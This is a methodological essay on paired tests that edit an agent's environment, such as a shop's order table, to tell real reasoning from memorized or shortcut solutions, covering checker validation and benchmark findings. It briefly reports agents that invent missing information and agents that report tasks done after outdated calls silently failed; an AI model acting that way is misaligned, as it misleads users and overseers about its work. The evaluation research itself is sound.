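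Next, the tester lists rules that are wrong but still lead to #1058 in the original state. Four examples are:

- refund #1058, remembered from an earlier success
- refund the second row of a list that shows the oldest order first
- refund the largest delivered order
- refund the newest order above $100 that isn't in transit

"Not in transit" picks out the same orders as "delivered" here only because all of Ana's orders are either in transit or delivered. Rules that already fail on the original state don't need to be on the list. For example, an agent that ignores the $100 condition refunds #1063 and fails without any edit.

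The tester then looks for an edit that makes the correct rule and the shortcuts point to different orders. Let g be the correct rule, h a shortcut, s the original state and T the edit. The shortcut passes the original version because h(s) = g(s), and the edit catches it if

h(T(s)) ≠ g(T(s))

A few lines of code can check this for every shortcut on the list. The table shows this check for two edits. One raises #1063 from $80 to $130, and the other changes the status of #1058 from "delivered" to "cancelled" and clears its delivery date.

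| Rule | Original | #1063 costs $130 | #1058 cancelled |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Correct order* | *#1058* | *#1063* | *#1041* |
| Remembered number | #1058 | #1058, caught | #1058, caught |
| Second row, oldest first | #1058 | #1058, caught | #1058, caught |
| Largest delivered order | #1058 | #1058, caught | #1041, missed |
| Newest above $100, not in transit | #1058 | #1063, missed | #1058, caught |

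Cancelling #1058 removes the old answer but leaves only two delivered orders, and the larger of them, #1041, is now the correct one to refund. An agent that always refunds the largest delivered order therefore passes. Raising #1063 avoids this because #1058 remains as a tempting wrong answer.

The effect of a change also depends on how the shop displays its orders. If the shop hides cancelled orders, the account page lists #1070, #1063 and #1041, newest first, so a replay that clicks the third row now reaches the right order by luck.

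The two edits together catch all four shortcuts. A single combined edit would also catch them. If #1063 rises to $130 and #1070 goes from in transit to cancelled, the correct order is #1063 and every shortcut leads to #1058 or #1070. But when an agent fails with the combined edit, either change might have caused the failure.

Watching an agent fail is a quick way to find shortcuts. Gardner and colleagues wrote their edits without using models, but they accept trying a model on a few trial edits to learn which phenomena are worth the effort.

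### Six kinds of edit

Both edits in the table change which record meets the conditions, but the right outcome can also change in other ways. For the examples below, suppose the shop has a setting that requires the user's approval for any refund above $150.

| Kind of edit | In Ana's shop | Right outcome afterwards | Catches | Can miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Make a different record qualify | #1063 rises to $130 | refund #1063 | a remembered order number | "not in transit" used for "delivered" |
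| Change a value the answer must report | #1058 now costs $145 | refund $145 on #1058 | a remembered amount | a wrong rule that still finds #1058 |
| Remove every qualifying record | #1041 and #1058 cancelled | no refund, and the agent says why | dropping a condition to find something to refund | giving up early for another reason |
| Add a second qualifying record | a second customer called Ana, with a delivered order of $150 | the agent asks which Ana | taking the first search result | asking a question on every task |
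| Flip a precondition or threshold | approval limit falls from $150 to $130 | the agent gets approval, then refunds #1058 | a remembered limit | asking for approval on every refund |
| Change the state after the agent has read it | a colleague refunds #1058 once the agent has listed the orders | one refund on #1058, not two | reading once and never checking again | a wrong rule for choosing the order |

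Changing a reported value only works if the agent has to output that value. If the refund tool pays back the full price automatically, the right call is "refund #1058" both before and after the edit. The end result changes, since Ana gets $145 instead of $140, but an agent that blindly replays the call still passes. This kind of edit suits requests for information, such as "How much was Ana's last delivered order above $100?"

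A threshold edit can change either the value or the limit. Raising order #1058 to $160 would also make approval necessary, but an agent that remembers the $150 limit from its training would pass without reading the setting. Lowering the limit to $130 leaves the orders table unchanged, so an agent must read the setting to know that approval is necessary.

*AppWorld-UL* (Chen, Trivedi et al., 2026) uses three of these kinds of change: removing what the user wants, adding a second match, and creating a situation that needs approval. It builds on AppWorld, a simulated environment with nine everyday apps, such as Amazon and Spotify, that agents operate through more than 475 functions. The benchmark has one variant of each kind for each of 34 task templates. For example, a shirt is out of stock in the requested size, the user wants to attach a workout note but there are two, or an item's price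 has gone up and the user wants to be asked first. Some variants also change the wording of the request, so those are not strictly output-changing tests.

The researchers also added a simulated user, a language model with a short list of questions it can answer. If the agent asks one of these, the simulated user answers. Otherwise it deflects, for instance by telling the agent to decide for itself.

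Removing every qualifying record can make "no refund" the right outcome, and then an agent that crashes on the login page passes any checker that only looks at the database. AppWorld-UL solves this by having the simulated user give a new goal when the agent reports that the original one is impossible. The checker then tests for the new goal. In one task, the user wants an email forwarded to an address that doesn't exist. When the agent reports this, the user gives a different address, and the agent passes only if the email arrives there. In the shop, the user could answer "Then refund the $80 one", and the agent would have to refund #1063 to pass.

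Adding a second match creates a different problem, because the agent can guess correctly. An agent that never asks which of two notes to attach will pick the right one about half the time. Chen, Trivedi and colleagues therefore count a task as solved only if the agent also asked the necessary questions. They don't penalize extra questions, because some are reasonable, so an agent can ask about everything without lowering its score. A paired test can catch such an agent because the original version has only one Ana, so the tester can require the agent to finish without asking which Ana is meant.

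The best agent in their tests, running on Claude Opus 4.7, solved 61.8% of the infeasible tasks, 50.0% of the ambiguous ones and 60.8% of those that needed approval. It solved 35.7% of another 210 tasks that combined two or three of these kinds. The researchers' software discarded combinations whose edits conflicted, such as one that removed a red shirt from the order history and another that added shirts in several colours.

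GPT-5.5 solved 85.3% of the original AppWorld tasks but only 41.8% of the edited ones, which also required it to ask the user the right questions. When the researchers put the user's answers in the prompt, it solved 78.1% of the edited tasks. Most of the drop therefore came from failing to notice the problem or to ask about it. Some agents went ahead as if nothing were wrong, and others noticed that information was missing and made it up.

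Part of the remaining difference came from side effects of the edits. One edit moved a user's liked songs into a playlist called "favorites", so the agent had to find the playlist before it could do anything else. A matched control edit would help measure this extra difficulty. The main scores cover only the edited tasks, so they don't show how often an agent solved the original task but failed the edited version.

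Each of these edits took about six hours to design, implement and verify, or some 600 hours for the 102 variants. By contrast, Gardner and colleagues estimate that for many language datasets, one person can produce around 1,000 test items in about a week.

Changing the state during the run needs careful timing. If the colleague's refund goes through after a fixed ten seconds, a slow agent may first list the orders after that and never see a change. Triggering the edit on the agent's own action, such as the first call that returns #1058, works better. If the refund tool rejects a second refund on the same order, the database ends up correct whether or not the agent checked again, so the tester has to look at the trajectory instead.

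### How much the relation requires

After choosing an edit, the tester decides how much to require of the new outcome. The loosest relation says only that the outcome must differ from the original one. A stronger relation says in which direction it must move, and the strongest gives the exact outcome. Suppose #1063 rises to $130 and the agent either refunds one of Ana's four orders or refunds nothing. That makes five possible outcomes:

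| Relation | Outcomes that satisfy it |
|---|---|
| The outcome must differ from "refund #1058" | #1041, #1063, #1070, no refund |
| The agent must refund a newer order than #1058 | #1063, #1070 |
| The agent must refund #1063 | #1063 |

An agent that picks one of the five at random satisfies the first relation 80% of the time, the second 40% and the third 20%.

"Must differ" is weakest against an agent that reacts to any edit. Suppose an agent refunds #1058 when the orders look exactly as they did in its training data, and otherwise refunds the newest order. After the price change it refunds #1070, which is still in transit. The relation holds because the outcome differs from the original, and it would hold after almost any other edit, although the agent has never applied the conditions in the request. A test like this can't distinguish an agent that understands the change from one that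 is confused by it.

A stated direction is most useful when nobody can compute the exact answer. *Detecting Non-Optimal Decisions of Embodied Agents via Diversity-Guided Metamorphic Testing* applies this to route planning. In a simulated house, an agent took 367 steps to reach a toilet. When the researchers added an intermediate goal, it took 113. An extra stop can't shorten the best possible route, so the researchers could tell that the 367-step route was not the best one without knowing what the best route was. Another relation is that a stricter goal should not take fewer steps, so picking up a pillow should take at least as many steps as finding it. Across four planning models, an average of 31.9% of the tests violated a relation. Two bad routes can still satisfy a relation, as they would have if the agent had taken 400 steps with the extra stop.

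Even an exact relation can pass a wrong agent if it only compares the agent's two answers with each other. Take the question "What do Ana's delivered orders add up to?" The right answer is $340, and raising order #1063 by $50 makes it $390. A tester could avoid adding up the orders by requiring the second answer to be $50 more than the first. But an agent that wrongly counts order #1070 would answer $550 and then $600, which satisfies the relation. At least one answer has to be compared with the correct total.

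### Relations between lists

Many requests return a list, and the relation can then describe how two lists overlap. *Metamorphic Testing of RESTful Web APIs*, by Segura, Parejo and colleagues, presents six such patterns for web APIs, the interfaces through which programs send requests to an online service. Its examples come from YouTube and Spotify.

| Pattern | What must hold | Example |
|---|---|---|
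| Equivalence | same items in any order | a search returns the same videos however the user sorts them |
| Equality | same items in the same order | stating a default setting gives the same result as leaving it out |
| Subset | each narrower result lies inside the wider one | videos within 20 km of New York are among those within 50 km |
| Disjoint | no items in common | a search for 2D videos and one for 3D videos |
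| Complete | the parts add up to the whole | short, medium and long videos make up the full result |
| Difference | only the stated items differ | two uploads differ only in description, length and file size |

Equivalence and equality are no-change relations. The other patterns can describe an output that changes. Segura and colleagues usually change the output by altering the request, whereas an output-changing test for an agent alters the data. The patterns still apply if the tester keeps the request "List Ana's delivered orders above $100" and edits the orders. The original answer is #1041 and #1058. If #1058 is cancelled, the new list must be a subset of the old one. If #1063 rises to $130, the difference between the old and new lists must be exactly #1063.

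Segura and colleagues write the difference pattern as F \ S = D, where S is the first output, F is the second, and F \ S means the items in F that are not in S. For Ana, D is #1063. An agent that adds #1063 but loses #1041 still satisfies the formula, because the formula only covers new items. The tester should also require that S \ F, the items that disappeared, is empty.

Segura and colleagues tested the patterns by planting 317 faults in four small APIs written by students. Their relations exposed 302 of them. Some faults went undetected at first because the relations were too weak. For example, every set is a subset of itself, so a filter that removes nothing satisfies the subset pattern. The researchers had to require a *strict* subset, which is smaller than the original, and count the items to catch duplicates.

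Of the 15 faults that still survived, seven made the API return either nothing or everything, whatever the request. An agent that always answers "Ana has no such orders" would escape detection in the same way, because two empty lists are equal, are subsets of each other, and have no items in common. Segura and colleagues point out that any sensible ordinary test would catch this fault. For an agent, that test is the checker on the original version. The other eight faults changed something that didn't depend on the input, so they affected both outputs in the same way.

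The researchers also used the patterns to find real faults. They tested the Spotify and YouTube APIs with 60 relations and reported 11 issues, ten of which developers or other users confirmed. For example, the same Spotify search returned 21 albums in total with 20 results per page, but 27 with 50 per page. *Metamorphic Relation Patterns for Query-Based Systems*, by Segura, Durán and colleagues, later covered patterns for any software that searches data for its users, and Segura et al. (2022) describe a catalogue of seven patterns.

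### Databases that tell near misses apart

So far, the tester has had to think of the shortcuts. The closest precedent for generating them automatically comes from text-to-SQL, the task of turning a question into a database query written in SQL. Evaluators usually run the model's query and a trusted "gold" query on one database and compare the results. With this method, a wrong query can give the right result by coincidence. For example, if nobody in a table is exactly 34, a query for people over 34 returns the same names as a query for people aged 34 or more. *Semantic Evaluation for Text-to-SQL with Distilled Test Suites* (Zhong, Yu and Klein, 2020) addresses this problem.

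Their method has four steps:

1. Make small changes to the gold query, one at a time, to produce *neighbours*. A change might replace 34 with 35, "at least" with "more than", or one column with another, or it might drop a condition. The average query has 94 neighbours.
2. Generate 1,000 random databases with the same tables and columns. Besides random values, these include the constants in the query and close variants, such as 34 and 35.
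3. Go through the databases and keep one only if it gives different results for the gold query and some neighbour that no database kept so far can tell apart from it.
4. Count a model's query as correct only if it matches the gold query on every database kept.

Each neighbour gets only one change because two changes can cancel out. For example, replacing "more than 33" with "at least 34" changes both the comparison and the number, but selects the same people when ages are whole numbers.

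The original databases failed to separate about 5% of the neighbours from the gold query. The random databases separated more than 99%, and most of the rest meant the same as the gold query. Zhong and colleagues kept an average of 42 databases per query. They then rescored 21 submissions to Spider, a popular text-to-SQL benchmark, and found that scores based on a single database had been 6.5 points too high on average and 11 points too high on the hardest questions. They also checked 100 queries that Spider's official measure had rejected and their own had accepted, and all 100 were correct.

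The same steps work on Ana's request. As a query, it keeps Ana's orders with status "delivered" and an amount above $100, sorts them with the newest first and takes the top one. The original table already separates some neighbours. Dropping the status condition gives #1070, dropping the amount condition gives #1063, and sorting with the oldest first gives #1041. Others still give #1058:

| Rule | Original | #1063 costs $101 | #1063 costs $100 |
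|---|---|---|---|
| *Correct order* | *#1058* | *#1063* | *#1058* |
| Sort by amount, not date | #1058 | #1058, caught | #1058, missed |
| More than $101 | #1058 | #1058, caught | #1058, missed |
| More than $99 | #1058 | #1063, missed | #1063, caught |
| At least $100 | #1058 | #1063, missed | #1063, caught |

Two edits therefore catch all four neighbours: an output-changing edit at $101 and a no-change edit at $100. The right answer at $100 is still #1058, but the edit works because it places an order exactly on the boundary. "Sort by amount" is another form of the largest-delivered-order shortcut, so a tester using this method would have found that shortcut without thinking of it beforehand. Remembered order numbers and row positions are not small changes to the query, so they still have to come from the tester's own list.

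Testing on many states takes more computation for an agent than for a text-to-SQL model. A text-to-SQL model writes its query once, and evaluators can then run it on many databases. Running the gold queries on all of Zhong and colleagues' databases took 75 minutes on one processor. An agent normally leaves no reusable query, so each new state needs a new run of the agent. The tester can limit these runs by first computing the answers of the correct rule and its neighbours on thousands of candidate edits, then running the agent only on the few that step 3 would keep. Zhong and colleagues found in retrospect that one random database per query would have given the same verdicts on all 21 submissions as the full suite. They still recommend the full suite, because no single database separates every neighbour, but the result is encouraging for testers who can run the agent only a few times.

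Random data can describe impossible situations. Zhong and colleagues give the example of a basketball database that records both the scores and the winner. A random version might list team B as the winner of a game in which team A scored more. A query that finds A's wins by comparing scores would then fail, even though it is sensible. Zhong and colleagues also warn that their test suite covers the conditions in the gold query but not necessarily any extra ones in the model's query, and that developers who optimize for the measure may eventually produce queries that exploit this gap.

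### After distilled test suites

*Reimagining Text-to-SQL*, a 2026 survey, lists this measure, called test-suite accuracy, among those in current use, and notes the computation it requires and the need to generate realistic databases. More recent work looks for a separating database for each answer instead of preparing a set in advance. *SpotIt* (Klopfenstein, He and colleagues, 2025) gives a model's query and the gold query to a solver, a program that searches for values satisfying a set of constraints. The solver looks for a database with at most five rows per table on which the two queries give different results. The software then runs both queries on that database to rule out false alarms.

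They applied this to ten text-to-SQL systems on BIRD, a benchmark with 1,533 questions in its development set. Scores fell by 10 to 14 points. The top system dropped from 71.3% to 57.8% and from first place to fourth. The solver took less than four seconds on average when it found a separating database. Allowing two rows per table instead of one exposed many more differences, but allowing more than three added very little. Small tables are therefore enough to expose most of these mistakes, which suits a tester who wants to edit only one or two orders.

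Part of the drop came from flaws in the benchmark. Klopfenstein and colleagues examined 50 of the disagreements by hand and found that the gold query was faulty in most of them. The system's query was the main problem in 26%, and an ambiguous question in 10%. On 36 questions, all ten systems had passed the ordinary test but disagreed with the gold query on some other database, and in 31 of these the gold query was at fault. One gold query was supposed to find the youngest patient with an abnormal blood result, but a misplaced "or" made it accept an inconclusive result as abnormal. It still returned the right date of birth on the benchmark's own database. An edit that separates two rules can thus expose a mistake in the reference as easily as one in the agent, and the tester can't tell which it is from the disagreement alone.

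*The Stochastic Shift* (2026), which studies SQL queries that call AI models, shows that the original problem persists. One generated query left out the instruction to remove duplicates but passed because the benchmark's database had none. The paper also reports a test of a cheaper way to find a separating database, asking a language model to imagine one. This method rejected about 32% of the correct queries.

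## Working out the new correct outcome and discarding invalid pairs

Editing the state usually makes the old checker wrong. Once #1063 costs $130, a checker that still checks for a refund on #1058 passes an agent that repeats its old solution and fails an agent that reads the orders. The tester needs to work out the correct outcome for the new state and confirm that the edited task is fair.

### Three routes to the new outcome

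The most general method is to use a *reference solution*, a trusted program that computes the correct outcome from any valid state. For Ana's request, the query from the previous section can serve as the reference solution. It returns #1058 on the original state and #1063 after the price change, and it can compute the correct outcomes for a thousand more edits with almost no extra work.

Many benchmarks instead come with a recorded list of correct actions, which can't serve as a reference solution. The recorded action "refund #1058" still runs without an error after the price change, so a tester who used its result as the standard would treat the outdated outcome as correct. *EnvLunch* (2026), a method for training agents on tasks generated from the environment itself, guards against this with a filter. The filter runs each reference trajectory on several altered copies of the environment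 and keeps it only if every copy gives a non-degenerate result and at least one gives a different result from the original.

If nobody can write the program, the tester can do the task correctly on the changed state and save the end state. *VerifierBench* (2026), a benchmark for writing checkers automatically, includes an exchange task where this made a difference. One coding agent tried to reconstruct the expected state but failed to produce a usable one, and its checker rejected all nine correct cases. Another agent carried out the exchange in the live environment and used the state it observed. Its checker accepted all nine correct cases and rejected all eight wrong ones.

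When a reference solution is wrong, it usually applies a wrong rule, which invalidates every pair for that task. *X-Coder* (2026) reports that 12.7% of reference solutions were wrong in a hand check of 150 generated programming tasks. Comparing the reference solution with a second program, written independently for the same request, exposes some of these errors. *Scaling the Scaling Logic* (2026), which generates logic puzzles, uses three such programs for each family of puzzles. In a hand check of 100 families, 15 were unusable. In five of those, the programs applied different solving rules, and comparing them flagged the problem.

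The tester can also *bind* the checker to the state by writing it with blanks that are filled from the loaded database. DigiWorld does this with parameterized database queries. For "Send $50 to Alice", the software can look up Alice in whichever database is loaded and then check that the right payment appears. This takes little work when the request names its target. Ana's request doesn't name the order, so someone has to write a query that selects it, and that query is already a small reference solution.

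Binding fails when a value that should have changed stays fixed. For example, the checker may look up the new order number but still expect a refund of $140. Binding also fails if the checker reads the state at the wrong time. Suppose the query correctly skips orders that the shop has already refunded, and returns #1063 before the agent acts. If the checker runs the query after the agent has refunded #1063, it gets #1058 instead, and an agent that acted correctly fails the test. The tester should compute the answer from the starting state and store it.

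Finally, a person can label the changed state. For four orders this takes a minute, but complicated tasks take much longer. *QUEST* (2026), which generates research tasks for training agents, reports that one task can have over 2,000 lines of scoring code and take more than an hour to inspect. People also disagree. For *TerminalWorld* (2026), a benchmark of command-line tasks, three experienced developers judged whether each of 150 generated tasks kept its original purpose, and each pair disagreed on 5% to 7% of the tasks.

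| Route | Cost | Typical error |
|---|---|---|
| Reference solution | high at first, then almost nothing per state | a wrong rule, repeated in every pair |
| Checker bound to the state | low if the request names its target | a value left fixed, or read too late |
| Label by a person | the same again for every new state | a slip or a judgement that others don't share |

A sensible approach is to have a program label most states and to test it against a dozen labeled by a person, including edge cases such as an order of exactly $100.

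Testers who build their own environment can decide the answer first and create the data around it. Chung, Byun and colleagues (2026) did this for 1,800 tasks on ten simulated websites in *Where Did It Go Wrong?*. Their software picks conditions, such as a price of at most $300 and a rating of at least 3.5, writes the instruction from them, and fills the site so that exactly one item qualifies. It can also add items that look the same in the search results and differ only on their own pages. To turn one of these tasks into a pair, a tester could generate a second set of items for the same instruction.

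### Five conditions for a valid pair

A correct label doesn't make a pair valid. The edited version must also meet five conditions:

1. Linked records still agree with each other.
2. The task is possible, or deliberately impossible with a defined right response.
3. The task isn't already done at the start.
4. The new outcome differs from the old one.
5. The request still has one reading.

D'Oro and colleagues automated the first three for DigiWorld, which has too many configurations to check by hand. Its 387 task templates include "Send $<amount> to <recipient>". Filling in the blanks gives over 4,300 task instances, and each app comes with about ten databases, ten themes and ten starting screens. Together these make over 3.2 million configurations that passed the checks, which run before any agent does. None of the ten earlier benchmarks that D'Oro and colleagues rated had an automated check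 of every configuration, although three had some code to set up the conditions that a task needs.

**Consistent records.** If the tester raises #1063 to $130 in the orders table but the payments table still shows $80, an agent could reasonably refund $80. DigiWorld's coherence check addresses the related problem that records added for a task may not fit the loaded database. The added records contain placeholders instead of fixed values. For instance, one placeholder becomes the number of a room that exists in the user's smart home, and another becomes an amount below the user's wallet balance. A placeholder for a transaction's time can put the new record in the middle of the existing ones.

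Placeholders keep an added record from pointing at something that doesn't exist, but they don't find every copy of a value the tester has edited. *Counterfactual Self-Evolving Agents for Evidence-Grounded Reasoning* (2026), which edits medical case records to change the evidence for a diagnosis, allows several small changes within one edit so that repeated or conflicting statements can change together. In the shop, the tester can search every table for the old price, or change it through the shop's administration page, which may update the linked records automatically.

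DigiWorld checks each task instance against each database and lists the databases in which the task is possible. A rule can require enough rows in a table, enough rows that meet a combined condition, a balance that covers the amount in the request, or space for another record where the app limits the number. The software also derives rules from a task's placeholders, so a task that mentions a room requires a database with at least one room.

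Such rules cover only the obstacles that someone anticipated. Dong and colleagues found an OSWorld task that asked for the battery percentage on a virtual machine with no battery. Carrying out the reference solution through the agent's own tools is a surer test. *τ-Emotion-Bench* (2026), a customer-service benchmark, replays every reference trajectory. A person using the agent's tools also completed selected tasks that every model had failed.

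For a deliberately impossible version, the tester instead checks that the reference solution returns no order after #1041 and #1058 are cancelled. The checker must require the response the tester defined, such as giving no refund and explaining why.

DigiWorld's triviality check ensures that the agent has work left to do. It runs the complete checker on the starting state and discards the configuration if that state already passes. In the shop example, this would catch a copy of the database in which #1063 already has a refund.

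Tasks whose correct end state matches the starting state, such as those where "no refund" is right, need more care because an agent can pass them by doing nothing. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) found that an agent that did nothing passed 38% of the airline tasks and 6.0% of the retail tasks in τ-bench, an earlier customer-service benchmark where the right response is sometimes to refuse a request. An agent that printed all the data passed slightly more, because some tasks only required a certain word or number to appear in its messages.

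D'Oro and colleagues' three checks don't require the two databases to have different answers, so a tester has to add that check by comparing the reference solution's results on both versions. For a matched control edit, the results must be equal.

The difference also has to be larger than the checker's tolerance. Suppose the request is "What do Ana's delivered orders add up to?" and the checker accepts answers within 5%. Raising #1063 by $10 moves the total from $340 to $350, but the checker now accepts anything from $332.50 to $367.50, so the stale answer passes.

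The edited task should have only one reading, but an edit can make a previously harmless ambiguity change the answer. "Most recent delivered order" could mean the delivered order that Ana placed last or the one that arrived last. If order numbers follow purchase dates, both readings give #1058 in the original. When the tester moves the delivery of #1041 to 15 March, #1041 becomes the order that arrived last, but #1058 is still the one she placed last. An agent that reads the table carefully and looks for the order placed last will return #1058, the stale outcome, which is also what a replay would return.

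The tester can write one program for each plausible reading of the request and discard the pairs on which the programs disagree, or make the request more precise in both versions. Mismatches between the request and the scoring are common in generated tasks. *VADE* (2026), a system that builds finance and law tasks from professional documents, repaired at least 76.7% of the tasks it finally delivered, most often because the question and the scoring didn't match, for example when the scoring required an item that the question never asked for.

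### How checkers go wrong

The worst mistake in a paired test is leaving the old value in the checker. The checker then fails agents that read the new value and passes agents that repeat the old one. These reversed verdicts look like strong evidence of memorization, as the results of the mismatched instructions in LIBERO-PRO did.

A checker can also reject a valid solution that its author didn't foresee. An agent might refund #1063 from the account page when the checker requires the log entry that the refunds page creates. Dong and colleagues examined 150 runs that the checkers of five benchmarks had marked as failures, and found that 16 (10.7%) had succeeded. On WebArena, which tests agents on simulated websites partly by matching text, 5 of 23 had succeeded. On WorkArena, whose checkers inspect particular records and fields in a business application, none of 24 had. The samples are small,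 but they suggest that checking records rejects fewer valid solutions than matching text.

*VeriCUA* (2026) uses a language model to write checkers for Android tasks. It instructs the model to read widely, for example by listing a whole folder instead of looking for one file name, because the agent may have saved its work in another valid place. It also asks for two checks of each requirement where possible, through different parts of the system.

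A checker can also be too lenient. One that only verifies that #1063 has a refund will pass an agent that refunds both #1058 and #1063, and that agent would pass both versions of the pair without choosing between the orders. The checker should compare the whole database before and after the run and allow only the expected changes, plus harmless ones such as log entries.

Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Veritas*, found several checkers that test too little. In one data-processing task, the checker compares five totals but not which customer each transaction belongs to, so a solution that assigns every transaction to "unknown customer" gets full marks. They also present a system that writes checkers automatically, and report that official checkers were mostly too lenient while generated ones were mostly too strict. On a set of command-line tasks, the system's own checkers rejected 97%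 of the runs that did nothing but accepted only 45% of the reference solutions. A tester who has a model write a new checker for each changed state should therefore expect some correct solutions to fail, which can be mistaken for replay.

### Testing the checker

The remedy is to run the checker on end states whose correctness the tester already knows. For the version in which #1063 costs $130, a small set might be:

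| End state | Required verdict | Mistake it would expose |
|---|---|---|
| $130 refunded on #1063 | pass | old order number or amount in the checker |
| The same, after the agent also opened #1041 | pass | demanding one exact list of steps |
| No refund | fail | accepting the starting state |
| $140 refunded on #1058 | fail | accepting the stale outcome |
| $80 refunded on #1063 | fail | ignoring the amount |
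| Refunds on both #1058 and #1063 | fail | ignoring side effects |

The row for the stale outcome is the most important. The tester should also run the test in reverse and confirm that the original checker accepts the refund on #1058 and rejects the one on #1063.

Zhang and colleagues built similar sets from the reference solutions of existing benchmarks. They removed a step or changed a value slightly to get *near misses*, which must fail. They added a harmless action to get *equivalents*, which must pass. They also deleted individual tests from a checker to see whether this would change the verdict on any end state in the set, and ran everything three times to detect unstable verdicts.

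On τ²-bench, the successor of τ-bench, the checker made every distinction correctly on 89 of 146 tasks. On another 33, it rejected doing nothing but accepted at least one near miss, catching only 53% of the near misses on average. On the remaining 24 tasks, all from the airline part, the correct run changes nothing in the database, so doing nothing passed the database comparison. No checker rejected an equivalent. A model that acts as judge can also be inconsistent. On MCP-Atlas, where one model scores all answers, the verdict changed on 72 of the 500 tasks when the researchers submitted the same answer twice.

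The known-bad states need checking too. On 33 command-line tasks, Zhang and colleagues made 133 damaged versions of correct solutions by cutting scripts short or corrupting files, and the official tests accepted 44. In 15 of these, the damage didn't change the result, for instance because it removed only a printed message. They reviewed the other 29 by hand and found that 19 still met every task requirement, while 10 exposed gaps in the tests.

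Invented end states are also easier to judge than those that agents produce. In *VeriEvolve*, Li, Yuksel and colleagues (2026) had language models write both the checkers and the end states for 30 file-management tasks from the benchmark MCPMark. They compared the verdicts with those of the hand-written checkers, which took several hours of expert work per task, according to MCPMark's builders. The generated and hand-written checkers agreed on all 141 invented states but on only 113 of 122 states from later agent runs. In the nine disagreements, the generated checkers rejected six correct results and accepted three wrong ones.

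Li and colleagues fixed all three wrong acceptances using pairs of end states. They compared the wrong state with a correct one, chose a difference relevant to the instruction, and built two states that differed only in that respect. The revised checker had to accept one and reject the other without changing any of its earlier verdicts. This is in effect an output-changing test of the checker, since a single edit to the end state has to flip the verdict.

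A trial run with a few agents produces realistic end states of this kind, which a person can then label. *Async-RBench* (2026), a benchmark for agents that manage several tasks at once, did this with 405 run records and found that the person and the checker agreed on 96.6% of items. Its audit counts false rejections and missed violations separately, which is worth copying. Checker errors affect a larger share of pairs than of single runs. If a checker is wrong on 3.4% of runs, independently in each version, about 6.7% of pairs contain at least one wrong verdict.

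### How often generated edits are invalid

Generating edits that change the right answer was already difficult before agents. Howard, Singer and colleagues (2022), in *NeuroCounterfactuals*, used language models to rewrite positive film reviews as negative ones and vice versa. They judged 50 rewrites of each type without seeing the intended label. Only about half the rewrites of one type had changed the sentiment, and two earlier automatic methods did worse. One of those methods replaced "amazing" with "unimpressive" in the complaint that it was "amazing they had the guts" to call a film *Wuthering Heights*, which left the label unchanged because the complaint was already negative. Howard and colleagues concluded that they couldn't rely on such rewrites for evaluation.

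Their models were based on GPT-2, so the figure is weak evidence about current ones. Edits to a database also have an advantage over edits to a review, since a reference solution can compute whether the answer changed. Recent figures for generated tasks are lower but still substantial. In *τ-Emotion-Bench*, people reviewed all 580 tasks and corrected 101 (17.4%). In *TerminalWorld*, 14 of the 150 sampled tasks (9.3%) had drifted from their original purpose, by majority judgement. *X-Coder* found that 10% of its sampled programming tasks were not well defined. The edits to medical records did best, with 626 of 636 eligible records surviving construction and checking, though some of the survivors may still contain errors that the checks missed.

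These rates aren't directly comparable, because some were measured before the final corrections and some after. Only the medical records involved edits meant to change what an agent should conclude, so an output-changing test of a database agent could have a higher or lower rate. Testers therefore need to measure the rate for their own pairs.

Even a small share of invalid pairs can account for most of an agent's failures. Suppose 20 of 200 pairs are invalid and an agent fails all of those, along with 10 of the 180 valid pairs. Two thirds of its 30 failures then come from invalid pairs. Checking a random sample of pairs by hand before running any agent gives an upper bound on the share that are invalid. If none of the n pairs in the sample is invalid, the true share is below about 3/n with 95% confidence, which is about 10% for 30 pairs and 3% for 100.

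If a tester checks only the pairs that an agent failed and discards the invalid ones, any invalid pairs that the agent happened to pass stay in the test and make the score too high. If the tester finds invalid pairs after the run, they should write a rule that excludes them and apply it to every pair, passed or failed, before scoring again.

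## Running the paired tests and scoring them

An agent that fails the changed version of a task may have ignored the new data, but it may also have failed by chance, because it carried something over from an earlier run, or because any change to the data disrupts it. The tester can separate these explanations by controlling how each run starts and by adding a third version of every task, in which an edit changes the data but not the correct outcome.

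### Starting every run from a known state

Each run should begin from a saved copy of the state. Without a reset, the refund that the agent made in the original version would still be in the database when the changed version starts. In DigiWorld, as D'Oro and colleagues describe it, software loads the app's database and starting screen before every run. The tester should also reset the clock, because "last week" depends on today's date.

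The original version should go through the same loading script as the edited ones. If only the edited orders have a new "last modified" date, the agent could use that date to detect the edit. *MemHarness* (2026), which tests whether agents reject remembered advice that no longer applies, took a similar precaution. It used GPT-5.1 to make a small change to what the agent observes in 2,000 test items, such as putting a mug in a drawer that had been empty. GPT-5.1 was instructed to keep the structure identical so that formatting could not reveal the change.

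An agent that reads a copy of the database may still see old values after the tester resets the database. *ChurnBench* (2026), a benchmark for agents that work with changing company data, traces outdated answers to caches, precomputed totals and search indexes between the agent and the databases. Suppose the tester raises #1063 to $130 but the shop's search index still shows $80. A careful agent will refund #1058 and appear to be replaying a memorized solution. Before the run, the tester should look up the edited value through the agent's own tools.

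Memory needs the same care. Many agents keep notes, past conversations or saved scripts. Xu, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Experience Rot*, built a small calendar, task list and mail client, each in two versions that differ in one detail. In one version of the task list, for example, priority 1 is the highest, and in the other it is priority 4. An agent first completed a task and then received a similar one, either on the same version or, without warning, on the other. A third group had no earlier task. Here are the results over six models when the documentation gave the range of a value but not its meaning:

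| Earlier experience | Success on the final task |
|---|---|
| None | 63% |
| On the same version | 100% |
| On the other version | 23% |

As with the renumbered order, the agent must act differently here to reach the same end result. Even when the tool's definition listed a field's new name, experienced agents succeeded in only 49% of runs. The service accepted the outdated calls without an error, and the agents nearly always reported that the task was done.

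An agent that remembers the original version could fail the changed one because of what it did a minute earlier, regardless of what it learned in training. By default, the tester should clear everything the agent has stored. If the deployed product keeps its memory, the tester should also run the changed version with the memory kept, and record which condition produced each result. That memory should come from the agent's own run. Xu and colleagues found that a history written by researchers hides most of the damage if it includes a step that checks the result, because agents copy the check along with the call.

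Next, the tester shuffles the order of the runs. If all the original versions run on Monday and all the changed ones on Tuesday, a model update on Monday night will look like an effect of the edit. The only exception is the condition with memory, where the original has to come first.

Each version also needs several runs, because results vary by chance. In *Distilling Instructions into Weights* (2026), two runs of one robot model with the same random seeds agreed on success or failure in only 46 of 64 episodes. A tester who ran each version once could easily mistake such disagreement for an effect of the edit.

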